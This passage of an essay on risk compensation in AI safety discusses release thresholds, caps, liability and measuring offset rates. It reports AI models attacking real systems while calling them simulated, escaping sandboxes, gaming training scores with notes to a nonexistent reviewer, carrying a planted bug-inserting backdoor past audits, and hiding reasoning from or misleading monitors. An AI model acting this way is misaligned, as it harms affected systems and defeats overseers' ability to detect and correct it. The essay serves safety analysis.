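However, even with a limit on the risk from each model, the total risk can grow as the company releases more models. If it releases five, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The limit may also depend on what other companies do. Anthropic said its April rating of "very low" described the risk that its systems added to the risk from other developers. It believed the rating would also hold for the whole industry if everyone had similar models and practices. But a company that considered only the added risk could accept more danger as its rivals became more dangerous.

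The bigger problem is that the company has to measure the risk against thresholds that leave a lot of room for judgement. Mowshowitz describes an exercise in which small teams of biologists used Mythos 5 to plan a difficult project. Two of the three teams of generalists did better than all three teams of specialists. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that experts estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold but that it was a close call. Mowshowitz thought it had probably passed the threshold in the sense that mattered, regardless of the official definition.

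Anthropic's alignment risk rating has also changed without much change in the evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August because the hacking incidents had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A more cautious rating is sensible when a company has just been surprised, but an outsider can't tell how close "low" is to the point at which Anthropic would refuse to release a model.

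The contractor chats in the headline involved a simpler weakness, a missing safeguard. For several weeks, one route into Anthropic's systems lacked the classifiers that block dangerous biology, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody stole the models themselves. But a company that makes a safeguard a condition of access can overestimate its safety if the safeguard isn't running.

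### Models that suspect a test

Measurement gets harder if a model can tell when someone is testing it, because it may behave better in the test than it does elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test.

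Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weak sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported in November. If that improvement holds in real use, Anthropic could give the model about 12 times as many such tasks without causing more incidents. But if the true rate had only halved, 12 times as many tasks would cause six times as many incidents. Collman worried about this situation, in which perceived risk falls further than actual risk.

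A model that suspects it is being tested may look more dangerous than it is. During the summer's hacking incidents, Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems while writing that they were part of a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the scenario was simulated. They might behave better if they thought the target was real, so the test might exaggerate the danger. Anthropic doesn't know how well the result applies outside the test.

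For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure the effect directly by suppressing the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, then repeating some evaluations. Misbehaviour rose modestly, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful instructions. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little. These results are fairly reassuring about one model in April, but the method may not reveal every kind of pretence, and the researchers didn't use it in their most realistic tests.

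Anthropic relied more on watching Mythos Preview do real work for its staff, because the model's behavior there can't be a reaction to being tested. But ordinary work contains few of the extreme situations in which a model might do something terrible. A company also has to start using the model, and so accept some of the risk, before it can collect this kind of evidence.

Other checks have failed as well. Anthropic once trained a model to put bugs in code only after people had used it across several sessions with the same memory file. Its auditing methods for new models missed this behavior, although they had succeeded in three earlier exercises and a separate monitoring system did catch it. Its audits before release also did not reveal that its models would behave as badly as they did in the hacking incidents.

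More broadly, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that models are becoming harder to monitor. They can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and when asked to, they can better control what their written reasoning reveals. When a monitor could see only their actions, recent models also escaped weak simulated sandboxes undetected more often than earlier models did. The paper reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

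When a company has replaced human approval with automatic monitoring, a monitor that was good enough at the time might be less effective against the next model. If so, keeping the same arrangement raises the risk, even though nobody has decided to accept more of it. A model's written reasoning can also fool a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as only a simulation.

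### When companies hold back

Companies have also become more cautious after finding problems. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, apparently to get a better score. The company discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point. In April it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises.

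The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. After the hacking incidents, it paused hacking tests of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. These decisions took time and money, so they are better evidence of concern about safety than a public statement would be.

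Most of this work later resumed with new safeguards, so resuming it doesn't necessarily cancel out the safety gain. Before the pause, Anthropic had largely relied on the setup of each hacking exercise to keep models off the internet. Afterwards, it also had stronger sandboxes and a classifier that could stop a model trying to escape. Running tests is still riskier than running none, but Anthropic has kept the entire safety gain if it now runs the same number of tests on similar models. It has used up some of that gain if it runs more dangerous tests because the sandboxes are stronger.

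In August 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release. Anthropic was not slowing development in general. An unreleased model can still be dangerous if staff use it widely, and a company might withhold a model because it is too expensive to run.

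A company may withdraw a model because it is forced to, rather than out of caution. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, soon after releasing them, because the US Commerce Department used export controls to force it to, according to Lawfare. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

Still, these cases weaken the objection that AI companies are already going as fast as they can. At least one has given up time, features and sales because of safety risks, and OpenAI accepted a less enjoyable ChatGPT for a while. This restraint makes risk compensation possible, because a company can relax it when its safeguards improve.

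Model 2 could test this. If Anthropic is withholding it because of the danger, better safeguards may lead to its release, as they did for Fable 5. If the reason is cost, cheaper computing is more likely to lead to a release, and better safeguards would mostly make the model safer for its current users.

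## Ways to stop a safety gain from being offset

The most direct remedy for risk compensation in AI is to keep limits on risky behavior in place when safety improves. Similarly, a driver who buys a car with better brakes still has to obey the speed limit, so they can't offset the extra safety by driving above it, which is one of the main ways they otherwise might.

### Capping capability or deployment

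A cap would limit the capability of the models a company may train, how widely it may deploy them, or how much autonomy it may give them. In Trammell's example, the risk would have fallen to 22% instead of rising to 53% if a law had kept the developer at its original level of capability.

Rival companies might even want a cap. In the example with two equal firms, both would have been better off if neither had used the safety breakthrough to compete harder. Holding back alone would put either firm at a disadvantage, but a cap on both would let them hold back together.

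Speed limits provide some evidence that caps matter. In *Speed limit increases are tied to 37,000 deaths over 25 years* (2019), IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, compared states' death rates per mile from 1993 to 2017. A 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with 8% more deaths per mile on interstates and freeways and 3% more on other roads, after adjustment for unemployment, young drivers and seat belt use. An earlier version of the study, reported by Automotive Fleet, attributed 1,900 deaths in 2013 to higher limits, about the number of lives frontal airbags saved that year.

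The study doesn't show that states raised their limits because cars had become safer, so this isn't necessarily risk compensation. Supporters of higher limits usually said that most drivers were already breaking the old ones. But after a state raised its limit, drivers went even faster. An AI cap could erode in the same way if companies kept exceeding it and then asked governments to raise it to the level they had already reached.

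*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a strict cap on training, which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. The cap is set in arithmetic operations because inspectors can track AI chips and check what they are doing. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal, the coalition would monitor training above 10²² operations, ban further training of existing models above 10²³, and ban all training above 10²⁴, which is about three times what GPT-3 needed in 2020.

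The number of operations is only a proxy for capability. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time. An agreement would then be harder to enforce because more groups could break it. Scher and colleagues accept that technical progress could weaken their proposal and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

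A cap on training also leaves a company free to deploy its existing models in riskier ways, just as a speed limit leaves a driver with better brakes free to follow too closely.

Legislators could instead define a cap by what AI systems can do, but they would have to word it carefully. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes an American bill that would also pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Readers may see this as a drafting mistake or as the purpose of a pause, depending on their view of current AI.

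A fixed cap gives companies less reason to pay for safety than a release condition like Anthropic's does. A cap that rises more slowly than safety improves would keep some of the incentive and some of the safety gain.

### Choosing research that is hard to use up

Researchers who can't change the law can still choose what to work on. Trammell advises them to make the medium-capability system that a company was going to deploy anyway much safer to deploy, without doing the same for the stronger system it was holding back. The company then has little reason to deploy the stronger one instead. He also prefers problems where companies would be slow to respond to a safety gain.

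He acknowledges the drawback that companies already put a lot of work into systems they are about to release, so an outside researcher may only replace work the companies would have done anyway. It is also hard to predict where a technique will stop helping. Christiano's team developed RLHF when language models were far weaker than today's, and companies still use it.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to avoid improving models' general capabilities. A researcher who wants truthful models, for example, should work on honesty and calibration rather than on accuracy, which improves with capability anyway. If a safety problem can only be studied in more capable models, they say, safety researchers can wait and use other people's results, since plenty of others are working on capability.

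This advice addresses only part of risk compensation. Following it keeps a technique from raising the performance ceiling, which matters most for a developer close to that ceiling. A developer far below it can increase performance whether or not the ceiling rises. Anthropic's classifiers made Fable 5 less useful than the same model without them, but still led to its release.

The main objection is that companies may not adopt a method that doesn't improve performance. Buck Shlegeris mentions in an essay for Redwood Research that staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers. He thinks a few employees who put safety techniques into practice could be an important source of safety, but they can only use techniques that need few resources.

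Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose two techniques would each cut a company's risk by 40% if it changed nothing else. The first also improves performance, so every company adopts it, but they all offset half of the gain. The second costs some performance, so only 30% of companies adopt it, but those companies offset none of the gain. If the companies are equally dangerous, the first technique cuts average risk by 20% and the second by 12%. The second would do better only if more than half of the companies adopted it. More generally, it wins when

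share of companies that adopt it > 1 − offset rate of the first technique

So a dual-benefit technique can be the better choice even with a large offset, though not if it backfires.

Hendrycks and Mazeika partly answer the objection, because they also want researchers to reduce the capability lost when a safety feature is added. Cutting that loss from 5% of performance to 1% makes adoption more likely without making the model better than it was before the feature. A law could also require the method, which would make the company's commercial reasons matter less.

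### Saying what a technique doesn't fix

Part of the danger comes from companies overestimating what a technique did. Researchers can reduce this by testing for the problems that remain and describing their results narrowly. For example, they might report that a technique halved how often a coding agent deleted the wrong files, that nobody has tested it on agents with access to customers' servers, and that there is no reason to expect it to stop an agent from deliberately deceiving people.

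*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that people easily confuse better performance with better safety. It calls for regulation that makes those who control and deploy AI better able to perceive and act on the risk of harm.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, criticise systems that describe an AI agent's actions as matching the user's "verified" intent. The word can mislead because software can verify that a payment stayed under a limit, but it can only estimate whether the payment was what the user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting the verified facts and the estimate separately, with a stated level of confidence for the estimate.

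They also suggest that AI developers may compensate for a different kind of protection. If software can easily undo an agent's mistakes, developers have less reason to build good checks to prevent them. This is a hypothesis, with no data on how developers behave.

Warnings can fail too. Bhatia and Neuman cite research showing that people who see too many security warnings begin to approve everything. A manager who gets 40 caveats with every test result may treat them the same way, so researchers should probably list first the untested uses that the company is considering.

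Trammell goes further and prefers, other things being equal, work that reduces risk by more than people believe. Researchers would be unwise to understate their results for this reason, because a company that caught them would have less reason to believe their warnings. The preference also has limits, since a company has to know about a technique to use it.

Accurate beliefs don't prevent risk compensation, since even Trammell's well-informed developer offset more than the whole safety gain. Correcting a company's beliefs removes only the extra risk it takes by mistake. A good evaluation can also lead to a riskier release if it shows that the danger is smaller than the company feared.

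### Safety standards and the firms they cover

A legal standard can require a minimum level of safety whatever a company believes or wants. But a standard that covers the wrong firms can make products less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The paper models a regulator and two kinds of firm. A *creator* builds a general-purpose AI model, and an *adapter* turns it into a product for a particular use, such as medical screening.

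The regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. The creator decides how safe to make the model, and the adapter decides how much safety to add. If either firm pulls out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. Let *g* be the model's safety when the creator finishes and *f* the safety of the final product. With revenue equal to *f* and an even split,

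creator's payoff = *f*/2 − *g*²

adapter's payoff = *f*/2 − (*f* − *g*)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster the more a firm does. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49, but only from the adapter. The product is already safer than that, but the rule can still make it less safe, because the creator can now do no safety work and rely on the law to make the adapter reach 0.49. The creator loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The adapter barely breaks even, which is still better than pulling out. The table uses an equal split throughout.

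| Minimum safety required | Creator's model | Final product | Creator's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 from the adapter | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 from the creator and 1 from the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The third row applies the same formulas to a weaker standard, which lowers safety further. At a still weaker standard of 0.37, the creator would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so safety would return to 0.50. A standard of 0.50 or more can't backfire, since the adapter has to reach at least the old level. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this simple version, some weak standard on the adapter alone will backfire for any revenue split that gives both firms a share.

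Strictly, this is crowding out rather than risk compensation. The creator does less safety work because the law makes someone else do it, and nobody uses the product in a riskier way. But a government that used such a law to protect a safety gain could still lose part of the gain.

In the last row, the standards cover both firms, and both earn more than they did without regulation. A voluntary agreement wouldn't achieve this, because it wouldn't let each firm rely on the other as the law does. Once the creator had made a model with a safety of 0.5, the adapter would do best to stop at 0.75 instead of 1. The creator would then get only 0.125, so it wouldn't invest that much in the first place.

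In the full model, the firms also choose how much to invest in performance. If safety work makes performance cheaper, as a dual-benefit technique might, a standard that requires more safety also gives firms a reason to invest more in performance. When Laufer and colleagues simulated this case with standards on both firms, both invested in performance and exceeded the required level of safety. If safety work makes performance more expensive, firms invest less in performance. In the main illustration, which has one creator and three adapters, standards on both kinds of firm made the products safer and left performance unchanged.

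The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and punish every violation. It also assumes that an adapter can't make an AI model less safe than the creator left it, although further training can weaken safeguards in practice. It leaves out how much people use the product. A company that meets the standard exactly could still double its users and the harm, so a standard for each product works better with some limit on deployment.

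Writing the standard is also difficult. Shlegeris notes that lawmakers have to pick safety measures in advance, based partly on what outsiders can check, and that companies will lobby to change them. Governments also haven't settled what to regulate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with European and voluntary rules up to June 2026 and reports disagreement on key definitions and scope.

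### Making developers pay for harm to others

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to keep a safety gain without lawmakers having to choose the safety measures. If the company doubles the use of its product, it can expect to pay about twice as much in damages.

In the "dangerous valley" example, the developer would gain 10 from a release and bear only a tenth of society's loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe, so it would release its system at any risk below 10%. If it had to bear the whole loss, it would wait until the risk fell below 1%, and alignment work that cut the risk from 15% to 5% would no longer lead to a release. Full liability is slightly too strict here, because the developer would bear all of the harm but collect only half of the benefit. If it had to bear a total loss of 500, its threshold would be 2%, the same as society's.

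Liability makes the developer more careful but doesn't necessarily end risk compensation. In Trammell's model, a penalty after a catastrophe has the same effect as a higher *k*. Without a penalty, his developer would take a 39% risk before the safety work and a 53% risk after it. With a penalty of 2, the developer would build nothing before the safety work and take a 22% risk after it. The penalty lowers the risk in both cases, but safety work still raises it.

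Some evidence that liability affects safety comes from driving. Many American states adopted no-fault insurance laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, and estimates that the reduction in liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%. (NBER's summary of the study, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10%.) Drivers may have gone faster, drunk more before driving, or driven further. A company might respond more strongly to a change in liability than a driver who has never read the law, because it has lawyers and accountants to assess the change.

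Cohen and Dehejia also found that more car insurance led to more deaths, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose. AI companies will want insurance too. Insurers would preserve more of these companies' incentive to be careful if they charged more for riskier deployment, such as letting agents work without approval.

EU member states must update their laws by December 9, 2026 to make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, even if the manufacturer wasn't at fault, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of them had published draft laws by June. But the rules apply to defects, and a system that fails less often than its predecessor may not count as defective, even if wider use leads it to do more harm in total.

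Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. After an existential catastrophe, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. In a disaster big enough to bankrupt it, an AI company would have as little to fear from the courts as colliery owners did when their miners died.

### How to measure an offset rate

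Nobody has measured an offset rate for an AI technique, mostly because companies haven't published the necessary numbers. Recording them wouldn't be especially difficult. Before adopting a technique, a company would write down how much it expects the technique to reduce each kind of harm if nothing else changes. It could estimate this by replaying a sample of past tasks. Both before and after adopting the technique, it would also record how many tasks its models do, what they have access to, how much of their work people check, and how many incidents and near misses occur.

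Suppose a company's coding agents do 100,000 tasks a month and cause 40 harmful incidents. The company expects a new alignment technique to halve the number of incidents. A few months later, the agents are doing more work with less supervision.

| | Before | Expected with no other changes | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Share of actions that people check | 60% | 60% | 20% |
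| Harmful incidents a month | 40 | 20 | 33 |

The technique should have prevented 20 incidents, but the total fell by only 7, so the offset rate is 1 − 7/20, or 65%. If the technique worked as expected, the extra tasks account for 10 of the 13 incidents above the expected total. Less checking could explain the other three.

Some of the extra work might have happened anyway. Suppose similar teams without the technique increased their work by 20% over the same period. There would then have been 48 incidents without the technique, and 24 with it if it had changed nobody's behaviour. There were actually 33, so the technique prevented 15 incidents instead of 24, an offset rate of about 38%.

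Even that figure includes people who used the agents more because the agents had become more useful. A company could separate this effect from risk compensation by giving every team the improved agent but telling only a random half of them about the safety results. If the informed teams gave their agents more freedom than the others did, the difference would be risk compensation. This experiment could underestimate the effect, because the other teams may notice the safety improvement themselves. It also wouldn't capture decisions that senior managers make for the whole company, such as whether to release a model.

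The company would need plenty of data. With 40 incidents in one month and 33 in another, the range within one standard error of the 65% estimate is about 20% to 110%. A year of data at each rate would narrow that range to about 53% to 77%. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the company would have to rely on near misses and assume that they rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe.

Anyone measuring the offset would have to look equally hard for incidents before and after the safety technique is introduced. Better monitoring afterwards would make the offset look larger than it is, and a model that has learned to hide its mistakes would make it look smaller. One solution is to have people check a random sample of tasks in the same way throughout. They would also need to score incidents by severity, because one attack on a customer's servers may matter more than 30 deleted files.

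An outside auditor should hold the original forecast. Otherwise, a company that wanted to report a low offset rate could wait for the results and then say it had never expected much from the technique.
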